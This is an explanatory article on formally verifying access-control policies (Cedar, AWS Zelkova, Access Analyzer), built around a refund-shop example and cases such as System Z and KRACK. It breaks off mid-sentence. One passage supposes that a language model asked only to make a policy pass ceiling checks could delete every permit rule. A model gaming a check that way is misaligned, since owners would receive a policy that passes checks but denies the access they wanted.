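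$$a + b > 2^{63} - 1.$$

A legitimate fee would never be that large, but an attacker could choose one that is, to switch off the forbid rule. In Amazon's agent gateway, the language model supplies the numbers in a tool call, but it cannot alter the customer's tier, which comes from a login token. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar verifier for CEL, Google's language for short conditions such as access rules. Among other things, the verifier checks whether an attacker can force an evaluation error.

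### Two wrong policies that pass every check

The refund shop wants to let agents refund up to 100 dollars without approval and up to 500 with a manager's approval, which would allow 600 of its 4,000 possible requests. Suppose a language model drafts two policies for the shop.

```
// Policy A
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { principal.role == "agent" && context.amount <= 500 };

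// Policy B
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { principal.role == "agent" && context.amount <= 100
    || context.managerApproved && context.amount <= 500 };
```

Policy A has the right upper limit but omits the approval condition. It contains the permit rule from the shop's original policy but not the forbid rule, so it allows 1,000 requests. The extra 400 are unapproved refunds of 101 to 500 dollars.

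Policy B includes every condition the shop cares about, but it lacks a pair of brackets. Cedar applies "and" before "or", so the requirement to be an agent applies only to the small refunds. The first line allows 200 requests, and the second allows 1,000 because it covers both roles. Both lines allow the 100 requests in which an agent has approval for a refund of at most 100 dollars, so the policy allows 1,100 in total. The 500 extra requests are approved refunds by contractors.

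Both policies pass every check in the table. Each consists of a single permit rule, so no other rule can shadow or cancel it. An agent can refund 80 dollars under either policy, so neither rule is contradictory, and a contractor cannot refund 80 dollars without approval, so neither is vacuous. Neither policy contains sums that could overflow. The finer test for idle parts also finds nothing, because each comparison affects some request. A correct policy for the shop, with the brackets in the right place, gets the same results.

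No check of this sort could do better, because policies A and B would each be right for a different shop. Policy A would suit a shop that trusted its agents with 500 dollars, and policy B would suit one whose managers could approve refunds by anyone. A check that rejected policy A would be wrong for the first shop, and a check that accepted it would miss the error in ours.

The argument holds for every check that needs no statement of intent. The verdict of such a check, $V(P, S)$, depends only on the policy $P$ and the schema $S$. A shop could want to allow or deny each of the 4,000 requests, so there are $2^{4000}$ possible intents. Any given policy is right for exactly one of them, but $V(P, S)$ is the same whichever one the owner has. A clean report therefore can't certify that a policy is the one its owner wanted.

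Cedar's documentation gives a similar example about spelling. If a rule refers to a type called "Uzer", Cedar cannot determine from the rule alone whether the author meant "User", since both are well-formed names. A schema resolves this by listing the names that exist, but it does not specify who should get a refund.

These checks are still useful because nearly all authors write rules to change what happens. A rule with no effect is therefore good evidence of a mistake, even if nobody knows what the rule was supposed to do. The checks take seconds and require no extra work from the author. When Al-Shaer and colleagues ran their tool on real firewalls at their university and at nearby companies, it found many anomalies that people had missed when inspecting the rules by eye. Amazon now runs such checks when someone attaches a policy to an agent gateway. According to AWS, if the checks find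 a logical error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

### A warning does not identify the faulty rule

Suppose another draft for the refund shop has three rules:

```
// Permit 1
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { principal.role == "agent" && context.amount <= 100 };

// Permit 2
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
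when { principal.role == "agent" && context.managerApproved
    && context.amount <= 500 };

// Forbid
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 };
```

The policy allows only 200 requests, all of them refunds of at most 100 dollars made by agents. Permit 2 never changes a decision, because permit 1 already allows the approved refunds up to 100 dollars and the forbid rule blocks those above 100. Neither rule alone makes permit 2 redundant, so a tool that only compared pairs of rules would report nothing. Checking permit 2 against the whole policy reveals the problem.

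Deleting permit 2 is the obvious response to a warning about it. The forbid rule is then idle, because no permit rule allows anything above 100 dollars, and a tool that checks for idle forbids will warn about it too. Deleting the forbid rule leaves only permit 1. There are now no warnings, but the policy still allows only 200 requests, and agents cannot make the 400 approved refunds that the shop wants.

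The mistake was in the forbid rule, even though the warning was about permit 2. Deleting the forbid rule from the original policy also produces a clean report. Permit 2 then takes effect, and the policy allows exactly the 600 intended requests.

| Change to the draft | Requests allowed | Remaining warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Permit 2 never changes a decision |
| Delete permit 2, then the forbid | 200 | None |
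| Delete the forbid | 600 | None |
| Add `unless { context.managerApproved }` to the forbid | 600 | The forbid is idle |

It is dangerous for a person or an AI system to clear a warning by deleting a rule that never changes a decision. The deletion cannot change the permit set, so if the policy was wrong, it stays wrong, and the one visible sign of the mistake is gone. In this draft, permit 2 was the only evidence that anyone wanted to allow approved refunds above 100 dollars. Al-Shaer and colleagues designed their tool to warn administrators rather than correct rules itself, because they thought administrators should have the final say on policy changes.

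The last repair in the table gives the shop exactly what it wants, but a tool could still warn about it. With the added clause, the forbid rule blocks unapproved refunds above 100 dollars, which neither permit rule allows anyway. A careful author might still keep the forbid rule to protect against later changes. For example, if a colleague adds policy A's rule, the forbid rule will block the 400 unapproved refunds that the new rule would otherwise allow.

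Policy authors may intend what these checks flag, even when the effect is drastic. Al-Shaer and colleagues note that an administrator may shadow a rule on purpose to block some traffic for a while. The emergency stop that AWS recommends is a forbid rule with no conditions. It is vacuous, cancels every permit rule and makes the policy deny every request. A tool that rejected every policy with such findings would also reject the emergency stop.

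## Checking a policy against a written requirement or an earlier version

Policies A and B passed every intent-free check, although A let agents refund up to 500 dollars without approval and B let contractors issue approved refunds. To catch such mistakes, a solver needs something to compare the policy with, usually a second policy. This may be a written requirement or the version that was running last week.

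### Inclusion, equivalence and disjointness

Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the formulas for two policies $P_1$ and $P_2$. Cedar's analysis library can test three relations between the sets of requests that the policies permit. If a relation does not hold, the library returns a request that violates it.

| Relation | The solver looks for a solution to | What "no solution" certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: $\mathrm{sem}(P_1) \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(P_2)$ | $A_1 \land \lnot A_2$ | $P_1$ allows nothing that $P_2$ denies |
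| Equivalence: $\mathrm{sem}(P_1) = \mathrm{sem}(P_2)$ | $(A_1 \land \lnot A_2) \lor (A_2 \land \lnot A_1)$ | Both policies decide every request alike |
| Disjointness: $\mathrm{sem}(P_1) \cap \mathrm{sem}(P_2) = \emptyset$ | $A_1 \land A_2$ | No request is allowed by both |

Checking equivalence is most useful when someone tidies up a policy without meaning to change what it allows. Cutler and colleagues give an example from a to-do list application. One rule lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. An author merges the two into a single permit rule that excludes interns. The solver returns a request that the old policy allows and the new one denies, in which Aaron, an intern, asks to see his own lists. The policies differ because the merged rule excludes interns from both actions. If the exclusion covers only creating lists, the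 policies are equivalent, so any fault in the old policy is also in the new one.

Disjointness suits requirements about what must never happen. The refund shop could write a permit rule that allows exactly the requests it wants to rule out, such as all refunds by contractors, and check that its policy allows none of them. Policy B fails this check because the solver finds an approved refund by a contractor. The rule has to be a permit because a forbid rule on its own allows nothing. Cedar's library would count a forbid rule as disjoint from every other policy, and policy B would wrongly pass.

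### Ceilings and floors

Few written requirements determine whether every possible request is allowed. "Only agents may issue refunds" rules out refunds by contractors but does not set how much an agent may refund. Such a requirement can serve as a ceiling, the most a policy may allow. A policy $P$ respects a ceiling $C$ if $\mathrm{sem}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(C)$. A floor $F$ is the least a policy must allow, and $P$ respects it if $\mathrm{sem}(F) \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(P)$.

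Both can be written in the policy language itself, so their authors need not learn a second formal language. This is the approach of Zelkova, the analysis tool for AWS's older language IAM, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. In Cedar, the ceiling "agents only" looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
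when { principal.role == "agent" };
```

Nobody should deploy this as a policy, since it would let agents refund 1,000 dollars without approval. As a ceiling it restricts only the role and leaves the other limits to other ceilings. The shop needs three:

| Ceiling | Requests it allows | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 2,000 | Passes | Fails on 500 contractor requests |
| Never above 500 dollars | 2,000 | Passes | Passes |
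| Approval above 100 dollars | 2,200 | Fails on 400 unapproved requests | Passes |

A team that wrote only the first two ceilings would approve policy A, because the requests that both ceilings allow are exactly the 1,000 that policy A allows. A team that wrote only the last two would have the faulty specification from earlier, which left out the role. The requests that all three ceilings allow are the same 600 that the correct policy allows.

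"Agents only" and "approval above 100 dollars" are enough to reject both drafts. But together those two ceilings allow 1,100 requests, including approved refunds of up to 1,000 dollars, so a draft that omitted the upper limit would pass. To reject every draft that allows too much, the shop has to write ceilings that together restrict requests as much as the policy does. Writing them is still worthwhile because each ceiling is one short rule that a manager can check without reading the others, and it continues to apply when someone rewrites the policy. A mistake also escapes notice only if it appears in both the policy and the ceilings, which is less likely if different people write them than if one language model derives both from the same misreading.

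A ceiling must also allow every action that the requirement doesn't cover. Backes and colleagues describe a university that wants people to read its computer science files only from its own network. The ceiling has one statement that allows reading from that network and a second that allows all other actions from anywhere. Without the second, a policy that let someone upload a file would fail, though the requirement concerned only reading. Vatsa and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching each ceiling to one type of principal, one action and one type of resource, and comparing the policies only for that combination. However, actions absent from the requirements then go unchecked. Cedar denies them by default, but if a model adds a rule that allows one, the comparison with the ceilings will not detect it.

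A more basic weakness of checking only ceilings is that a policy that denies everything passes, because it allows nothing that a ceiling could rule out. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026), a paper on checking actions before they run, therefore treats whether a program allows what it should as a separate question from whether it is safe. A language model instructed only to make a policy pass the ceiling checks could do so by deleting all the permit rules. The checks also miss less drastic errors. The three-rule draft whose forbid rule blocked every refund above 100 dollars respects all three ceilings, although it allows only 200 of the 600 requests that the shop wants to allow.

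Two floors fix this. The first requires the policy to let agents refund up to 100 dollars with or without approval, which covers 200 requests. The second requires it to let them refund up to 500 dollars with approval, which covers 500. The three-rule draft meets the first floor but fails the second on 400 requests, and the solver might return a 300-dollar refund with approval as the counterexample. Policies A and B meet both floors because their only fault is allowing too much.

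Let $L$ be the set of requests that at least one floor allows, and $U$ the set that every ceiling allows. A policy passes all the checks exactly when

$$L \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(P) \subseteq U.$$

The policy may allow or deny any request that is in $U$ but not in $L$. If the shop writes all three ceilings but only the first floor, there are 400 such requests, so $2^{400}$ different permit sets pass. If it also writes the second floor, $L$ and $U$ are the same 600 requests and only one permit set passes, so the checks amount to an equivalence check.

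Vatsa and colleagues set the floor equal to the ceiling wherever the requirements list every way to gain access, and leave a gap between them elsewhere. They also describe a weaker kind of requirement, that a policy must allow at least one request from a given set. For example, a policy that denies everything would fail the requirement "some agent can refund something", but the three-rule draft would meet it.

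### Comparing a policy with its previous version

Many organizations never write ceilings or floors, but nearly all already have a policy running. A tool can compare the old version with the new one by checking inclusion in both directions. If both inclusions hold, the versions are equivalent. If only one holds, the new version is either more or less permissive than the old, depending on which one it is. If neither holds, each version allows requests that the other denies, so the two are incomparable, like policies A and B.

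AWS shows why the direction of a change can be hard to read from the text. A rule gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor adds a condition to the exception, so that it now applies only if the order also exceeds 200 units. An extra condition looks like an extra restriction. But if $u$ is the old exception and $v$ the added condition, the rule used to require $\lnot u$ and now requires

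$$\lnot(u \land v) = \lnot u \lor \lnot v,$$

which is easier to satisfy. An order for 73 limited-edition units used to be refused the discount and now gets it. The analysis marks the discount as "more permissive" and refunds, which the same policy also covers, as "equivalent". The shop may well have wanted to offer the discount on smaller limited-edition orders, and the comparison cannot settle that.

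Changes can also remove access by accident. In another AWS example, a photo-sharing application lets people see their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits this rule into three for readability, but one of the new rules forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new policy is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

The idea of comparing versions this way is about twenty years old. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a hypothetical company that discovers sensitive information on a public web page. An administrator hurriedly changes the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else has changed. The paper's tool, Margrave, analyses policies in XACML, an older standard language. It can check a policy against written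 properties, and it can list the differences between two versions even when no properties have been written.

Fisler and colleagues tried this on a university's rules for grades. The starting policy let professors view and assign both internal and external (final) grades. The next version added teaching assistants and carelessly gave them the same rights as professors. Margrave listed eight kinds of newly allowed request: assistants, whether or not they were also students, could view and assign both kinds of grade. Four of the eight involved external grades, and the researchers argue that a vigilant user would notice this at once, since adding assistants should not have affected external grades. When they compared the starting policy with a corrected version, Margrave listed only requests involving internal grades.

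A later version let professors' relatives take courses. The list of changes showed that some of the newly allowed requests came from people who were also professors, as can happen when two professors are married. Such a person could both receive and assign external grades. Fisler and colleagues found most of their planted errors this way, but they already knew what the errors were. An administrator facing hundreds of changes might be less vigilant.

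Margrave does not rank new access as worse than lost access. Fisler and colleagues reason that some changes are meant to publish information, and an accidental denial would then be the mistake to look for. Users can also prove properties of the change itself, such as that it leaves external grades alone. Writing $A$ for the old policy's formula and $A'$ for the new one's, this holds if

$$\bigl((A \land \lnot A') \lor (A' \land \lnot A)\bigr) \land (\text{grade} = \text{external})$$

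has no solution. A property like this is often easier to state than a full specification. Someone who tells a coding assistant to let teaching assistants enter homework marks may not be able to describe the whole grading policy, but does know that nothing else should change.

But the old version can be wrong. Suppose policy A is already running at the refund shop, and a model replaces it with the correct policy. The comparison will show that 400 requests are no longer allowed, just as it would if the model had blocked agents with a legitimate need. If the model instead rewrites policy A in neater form, the solver will prove the two versions equivalent, and the new one will still allow the 400 unapproved refunds.

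For IAM policies, AWS's CheckNoNewAccess tests whether an updated policy allows anything that the existing one does not. In AWS's example, the updated policy fails because it covers the same actions but leaves out a condition. AWS's documentation also points to reference policies that users can submit in place of the existing one, to test whether the updated policy allows anything the reference does not. Since the check looks only for added access, an update that removes everyone's access will pass.

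### Requirements that suit almost everyone

Some requirements are so widely shared that a vendor can write them once for all its customers. The main example is that private data should not be open to the public. Backes and colleagues illustrate the danger with a course folder policy that lets everybody read everything, except that students cannot read the exam answers. An author thinking only about students might find this reasonable, but anyone outside the university can read the answers and the class roster.

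Zelkova's built-in checks for public access can detect differences between policies that are easy to miss. Backes and colleagues compare two message-queue policies that both appear to restrict senders to a single source. In the second, an operator called `ForAllValues` changes the meaning to "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source satisfies this condition, so anyone can send messages. Zelkova marks only the second policy as public. Amazon also uses Zelkova when a customer signs up for GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, to verify that the customer's policy grants at least the permissions the service needs.

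A solver can check whether a policy is public only if "public" has an exact definition. Amazon wanted a definition that required no information from customers, so that customers could block public access with a single click. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes a method that extracts the trusted parties a policy names, such as particular accounts, networks or users. The policy counts as public if it allows access beyond this small set, such as through a wildcard that matches any account. A policy that shares files with a stranger because the customer mistyped an account number therefore does not count as public.

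IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, can alert the owner to that kind of mistake. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, explains that most users found it hard to work out which properties they cared about and write them as formal queries. The service therefore answers "who has access?" instead of "is this policy correct?". It produces a short list of findings, and the owner decides whether each is intended.

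Their example, with invented names, is a policy that allows requests from a company's office and warehouse networks, and from anyone at a partner firm called Birch. It then blocks the warehouse network except for people from a second firm, Ash. The service starts with the broadest possible finding, "anyone", and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any request that no narrower finding would cover. The policy allows no such request, so the service tries narrower findings. "Anyone on the office network" is needed because people from firms the policy doesn't name can get in that way. "Anyone from Birch" is needed because people from Birch can get in from other networks. The only remaining access is for people from Ash on the warehouse network, which becomes the third finding.

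The findings cover every request the policy allows, so if the owner considers all of them safe, the whole policy is safe. They can also cover some requests the policy denies. For example, the finding "Anyone from Birch" includes Birch's staff on the warehouse network, whom the policy blocks. Backes and colleagues accept this imprecision because it keeps the list short. They tested the method on 165 of the more complex policies in use. For 85% of these, the service reported at most half of the possible findings.

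Access Analyzer now offers several kinds of check, which AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* and AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describe. They differ in how much the owner has to specify:

| Check | What it looks for | What the owner supplies |
|---|---|---|
| External access | Access from outside a "zone of trust" | An account or organization to trust |
| Internal access | Users and roles inside the organization that can reach a resource | The resources that matter |
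| Unused access | Permissions, keys and passwords that have gone unused | A time period |
| No new access | Access that a reference policy does not allow | An earlier version or a ceiling |
| Access not granted | Specified access that a policy should not allow | The access to rule out |
| No public access | Possible public access to a resource | The type of resource |

The unused-access findings rely on activity records, so they cannot show that a permission is unnecessary. A role for restoring backups might go unused for a year and still be essential. The three checks at the bottom of the table can run before a policy takes effect. The service normally analyses a changed policy for external access within about 30 minutes, according to AWS, but owners can also preview the findings before deployment.

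Amazon runs these checks on a very large scale. In 2018 Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day, and answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, one of the solvers behind Access Analyzer, now processes about a billion calls a day across Amazon's products. IAM handles far more traffic, at 1.2 billion calls a second according to IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025). A proof about a policy covers every request until the policy or its schema changes, so the analysis does not need to run on each request.

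Generic checks cannot cover rules specific to one business. External-access findings depend on the zone of trust the owner sets, and AWS treats all sharing inside that zone as safe. If the refund shop's contractors have accounts in the company's organization, a check for outside access will not flag policy B.

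## Why a proof does not reach intent, and verified systems whose specification was wrong

A solver can compare a refund policy with a ceiling, a floor or last week's version, but the result is only as good as the statement someone chose to compare it with. Researchers in software requirements have worked out what else must be true for a proof about a program to show that people will get what they wanted.

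### What has to be true besides the proof

The best-known account is *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997. Its main claim, according to Zave's summary, is that requirements concern only the environment, the part of the world that a computer system is supposed to affect. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the car to come when someone presses the button, but the software can only switch the motor on and off and read the sensors at each floor.

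A requirement $R$ is a condition that people want the world to meet. A specification $S$ is a condition on the few things that the software can sense or control. To get from one to the other, engineers need facts about the environment, $E$, that hold whatever the software does. The three should fit together like this:

$$E, S \vdash R.$$

Jackson uses $\vdash$ to mean that $E$ and $S$ together are enough to prove $R$, without any other facts about the world.

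In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Suppose $S$ requires the software to stop the motor as soon as the sensor comes on. The car halts at $-8.25 + 8 = -0.25$, a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches instead of 8, it halts 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip on the step. The software still meets its specification and the deduction is still valid, but the assumption in $E$ that the car rises 8 inches is false.

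The same scheme applies to the refund shop. Let $R$ mean that contractors never pay out a refund, and let $S$ mean that the policy allows no request whose role is contractor. $S$ alone does not guarantee $R$. The shop's software must also check with Cedar before every refund and enforce its decision, and the staff database must list every contractor as a contractor.

| What has to hold | How anyone can settle it |
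|---|---|
| The policy meets $S$ | A solver proves it |
| $R$ follows from $E$ and $S$ | By argument, which a computer can check if someone writes all three formally |
| $E$ is true | By inspecting the software, the database and the way people work |
| $R$ is what the shop wants | By asking the people responsible |

Cedar's analysis tools cover the top row. Few people write $E$ down, so the argument in the second row usually stays unwritten too.

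Even a correct $E$ needs an agreed meaning for each term. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on Zave and Jackson's paper, defines a designation as the informal description of what a formal term refers to. The designation of `context.amount` might be "the refund in US dollars". If the shop opens a branch in Kuwait and the software there sends amounts in dinars, a refund of 500 dinars, worth more than 1,600 US dollars, still passes every check.

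Jackson warns that everyday words often make poor formal terms. Airline staff talk about flights all day, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight. Similarly, the shop's manager could ask whether store credit counts as a refund. If staff issue credit through a separate action, a ceiling on `issueRefund` does not limit that credit.

Some requirements cannot be captured in any specification because they depend on facts the software cannot detect. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot distinguish one passenger from another, so no software could do this. Similarly, the shop may want managers to look into each case before they approve it. Cedar receives only a true-or-false value, so it makes the same decision whether the manager spent an hour on the case or clicked without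 reading.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". In the refund shop those models are the policy and the ceiling, so a proof can show that they are consistent with each other but not that either one matches the actual shop.

### Only the owner can approve a specification

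Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that a tool for checking the specification itself would lack an oracle, the software tester's word for whatever determines the right answer, because the only oracle for a specification is the user.

A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Either reading can be written as an exact specification, and a verifier could prove a program correct against it, but only the person who made the request knows which reading they intended.

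Experts reading a specification can miss mistakes in it. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists $a$ and $b$ have in common. It required that the result contain no repeats and that, for every $x$,

$$x \in \text{result} \;\Rightarrow\; x \in a \land x \in b.$$

Expert reviewers had labelled this GPT-4-written specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification restricts which elements the result may contain but doesn't require it to contain any. Replacing $\Rightarrow$ with $\Leftrightarrow$ fixes this by also requiring the result to contain every shared element.

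An automated test found the hole by taking examples with known right answers, changing the answers, and checking whether the specification rejected the changed ones. The method is useful, but it doesn't replace the user, since someone had to supply the right answers. If that person had misunderstood the task, the test would have helped confirm the wrong specification.

Users cannot always say what a policy should allow. The "user" of an access policy is often a whole organization, and its security and sales departments may disagree about who should see a customer's file. There are also requests that nobody has considered. The refund policy lets an agent refund minus 5 dollars, and its owner may have no opinion on that until someone asks. In such a case, questioning the owner cannot uncover an existing intent, so someone has to decide whether to allow the request.

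### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) describe a dilemma they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. An administrator with a complete and unambiguous specification doesn't need a language model, because existing tools can compile the specification into a policy. But if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's interpretation against.

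One example is a specification that mentions storage "for logs and backups". A model might write a policy covering every storage folder with "log" or "backup" in its name, which would include a folder called "catalog-prices". Whether this is an error depends on which folders the administrator had in mind, and the phrase doesn't list them.

To test models on specifications that were as clear as possible, the researchers had the models write the specifications themselves. A model explained each of 587 AWS policies in English, then rebuilt the policy in a fresh conversation from that explanation alone. An automated analysis checked whether the two policies were equivalent. Among reasoning models, the share of equivalent policies ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%, with Grok 3 scoring highest. The researchers conclude that models introduce errors even when there is no ambiguity. But the failures may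 lie partly in the explanations, because no reader could restore a condition that an explanation left out.

Another part of the experiment avoids this problem. The models saw the original policy and had to predict its decision on 20 requests, half of which it allowed. The reasoning models were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Current models may predict better than these older ones, but a solver answers such questions exactly.

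The first half of the dilemma is largely right about access policies. Once the refund shop's ceilings and floors settle all 4,000 requests, joining the conditions of its three ceilings with "and" already gives a correct policy. A model could still make that policy easier to read, and a solver could confirm that the two versions are equivalent, but the hardest work is already done. Other kinds of software are different. "Return the same numbers in ascending order" completely specifies a sorting program but contains no method for sorting, so a model that writes the program has to supply one.

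A model can also help write the specification. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which several AI agents turn the prose standards for network messages into a formal description. A verified compiler then turns the description into a program that reads those messages. The system has done this for 20 standard formats. The compiler guarantees that the program matches the description, but the description may still differ from the prose.

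The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because a specification can be incomplete without being ambiguous. "Only agents may issue refunds" does not mention amounts, but it is exact about contractors. With no specification, the shop's policy could have any of $2^{4000}$ permit sets. That sentence settles 2,000 requests and leaves $2^{2000}$ possible permit sets, a tiny fraction of the original number.

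This count makes the ceiling look more useful than it is, since language models don't pick permit sets at random. Their mistakes cluster around plausible misreadings, and a ceiling is useful only if it excludes those. "Agents only" catches policy B, which let contractors issue approved refunds, but not policy A, which left out the need for approval. Lahiri reports a comparable result for ordinary code. When language models wrote conditions that a program's output should satisfy, the conditions caught only one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. They were still worth having, because an older tool had missed some of those bugs.

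Another reply to the paradox is that people may find it easier to approve small pieces of a specification than to write all of it. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri worked on, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different outputs across them. It then shows the user one such input with a proposed output, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so the gain may be smaller for a hospital's access rules.

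In the refund shop, asking the manager two questions would be enough to choose between policy A, policy B and a correct draft. The first is whether an agent may refund 300 dollars without approval. The manager says no, which eliminates A. The second is whether a contractor may refund 300 dollars even with approval. The manager says no again, which eliminates B. AutoCedar, which turns requirements documents into Cedar policies, also has people approve formal statements before it writes the policy.

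Choosing questions this way misses any mistake that all the drafts share. All three drafts here let an agent refund minus 5 dollars, so they never disagree about it and nobody asks the manager about it. A partial specification has the same limit, because it excludes only what somebody thought to exclude. The paradox is overstated, because it leaves out specifications that are exact but incomplete. But it does hold for the part a specification leaves unstated, because there is nothing to check a model's reading of that part against.

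Engineers have long seen systems fail even though their proofs were correct. In some cases, they had proved the wrong property. In others, nobody had stated a property the system needed, or the proof relied on a false assumption.

### A wrong property: System Z

In the 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of security for computers that hold military secrets. Each user or program has a clearance, and each file has a classification. A state of the system is secure if it meets three conditions:

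- Nobody has access to read or write a file classified above their clearance.
- Nobody can read at one level while writing at a lower one, which would let secrets leak downwards.
- A table of permissions lists every access that is in use.

Under their Basic Security Theorem, a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if no step adds an access that breaks the conditions and each step withdraws any existing access that no longer meets them.

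The model became the most widely accepted basis for verifying security, and some people cited the theorem as a reason to trust it. McLean (1987) responded in *Reasoning About Security Models* by describing an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever anyone asks for access to anything, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest security level, adds the permission to the table and grants the request.

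Suppose a clerk with the lowest clearance asks to read a secret report. System Z moves the report and everything else to the lowest level, so the clerk's clearance is now high enough and nobody can leak secrets to a lower level. It also adds the clerk's access to the table. The new state meets all three conditions, and so does every later one. System Z is therefore secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, although anyone can read anything.

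The proof correctly establishes that each state is secure, but the security people wanted also depends on how the system gets from one state to the next. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean had already reversed the rule about writing, so that people could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the reversed rule. Since the theorem holds for opposite definitions of security, it gives no reason to believe that either one is right.

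In *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, Bell (1988) agrees that System Z meets the definition but denies that it refutes the model, because he and LaPadula had claimed to capture only three aspects of security. Anyone who dislikes System Z can add tranquility, the condition that classifications do not change. On this view, the failure came from omitting a property rather than from including a wrong one.

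McLean had considered that defence. The published model contains a rule for changing a file's classification, and he thought a system that never allowed such changes would be too restrictive to use. He also worried about assumptions that "everybody knows" but nobody writes down, because they disappear when the people who know them retire.

Bell also argues that some people would want System Z's behaviour. He describes a portable computer for soldiers who watch the enemy from forward positions. If they are about to be captured, it has to overwrite every file and then mark all the files as unclassified. In the formal model this looks much like System Z, because the model does not represent the overwriting. An analyst who finds such a rule in a design should ask the designer, "Is that what you meant?" The mathematics is the same whether the designer answers "absolutely not" or "absolutely".

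A Cedar policy that lets contractors change their own role fails in the same way as System Z. Contractors can make themselves agents and issue refunds, and every refund satisfies the ceiling "agents only". To prevent this, the shop would need another ceiling on who may edit roles.

A ceiling can also be wrong in a way that makes no difference at first. If someone writes "anyone but contractors" where the shop meant "agents only", the two ceilings agree on all 4,000 requests, because agents and contractors are the only roles. When the shop later hires trainees and adds a third role to the schema, that creates 2,000 new requests, and the badly worded ceiling allows all of them.

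### Missing properties: Wi-Fi keys, a support role and a zip program

When a phone joins a WPA2 Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford University published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could still use a key reinstallation attack (KRACK) to decrypt traffic.

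The phone answers the third message with the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth message does not arrive, the access point sends the third again. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the phone install the same key a second time, which resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. The phone may then encrypt two packets, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the same stream of bits $k$. Writing $\oplus$ for the operation that combines bits (exclusive or), an attacker who intercepts both encrypted packets can compute

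$$(p_1 \oplus k) \oplus (p_2 \oplus k) = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

The key stream cancels out. If the attacker can guess one packet, for instance because it is a standard message, the other follows.

KRACK violates neither property in the proof. The attacker never learns the key, and both devices are what they claim to be. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key, so it did not rule out installing it twice.

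The refund shop has a similar gap. A manager approves a refund of 300 dollars, and the agent submits it twice. Both requests are in the permit set and stay within all three ceilings. Because Cedar evaluates each request separately, no ceiling can require that an approval be used only once. The shop's own software has to track which approvals have been used.

Amazon's case involved no proof. AWS (2021) reported that the policy for its automated support systems had "inadvertently" included the `S3:GetObject` permission, which allows the holder to read files that customers keep in Amazon's S3 storage service. The permission was in place from 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021 until 08:23 the next morning, just over eight and a half hours. The policy was well formed, and thousands of legitimate policies contain the same permission, but there was no check to ensure that this particular role never had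 it.

Such a ceiling would be one line long, and a solver would have rejected the change at once. Comparing the new policy with the old one would also have shown the added access, but someone would still have had to recognize it as a mistake. AWS reversed the change and said it was adding safeguards to stop the support policy from accidentally granting access to data.

According to AWS, nobody used the permission or could have used it, because only a few tightly controlled support systems can take on the role and those systems have no function for reading stored files. In Jackson's terms, the policy violated the specification, but the requirement still held because of facts about the environment. AWS publishes every change to such policies, so anyone could see the permission appear, but outsiders could not inspect the support systems to verify the rest of AWS's account.

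A recent example involves software that AI systems both wrote and verified. In 2026 ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, which is called lean-zip. One of the main theorems is that for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d.$$

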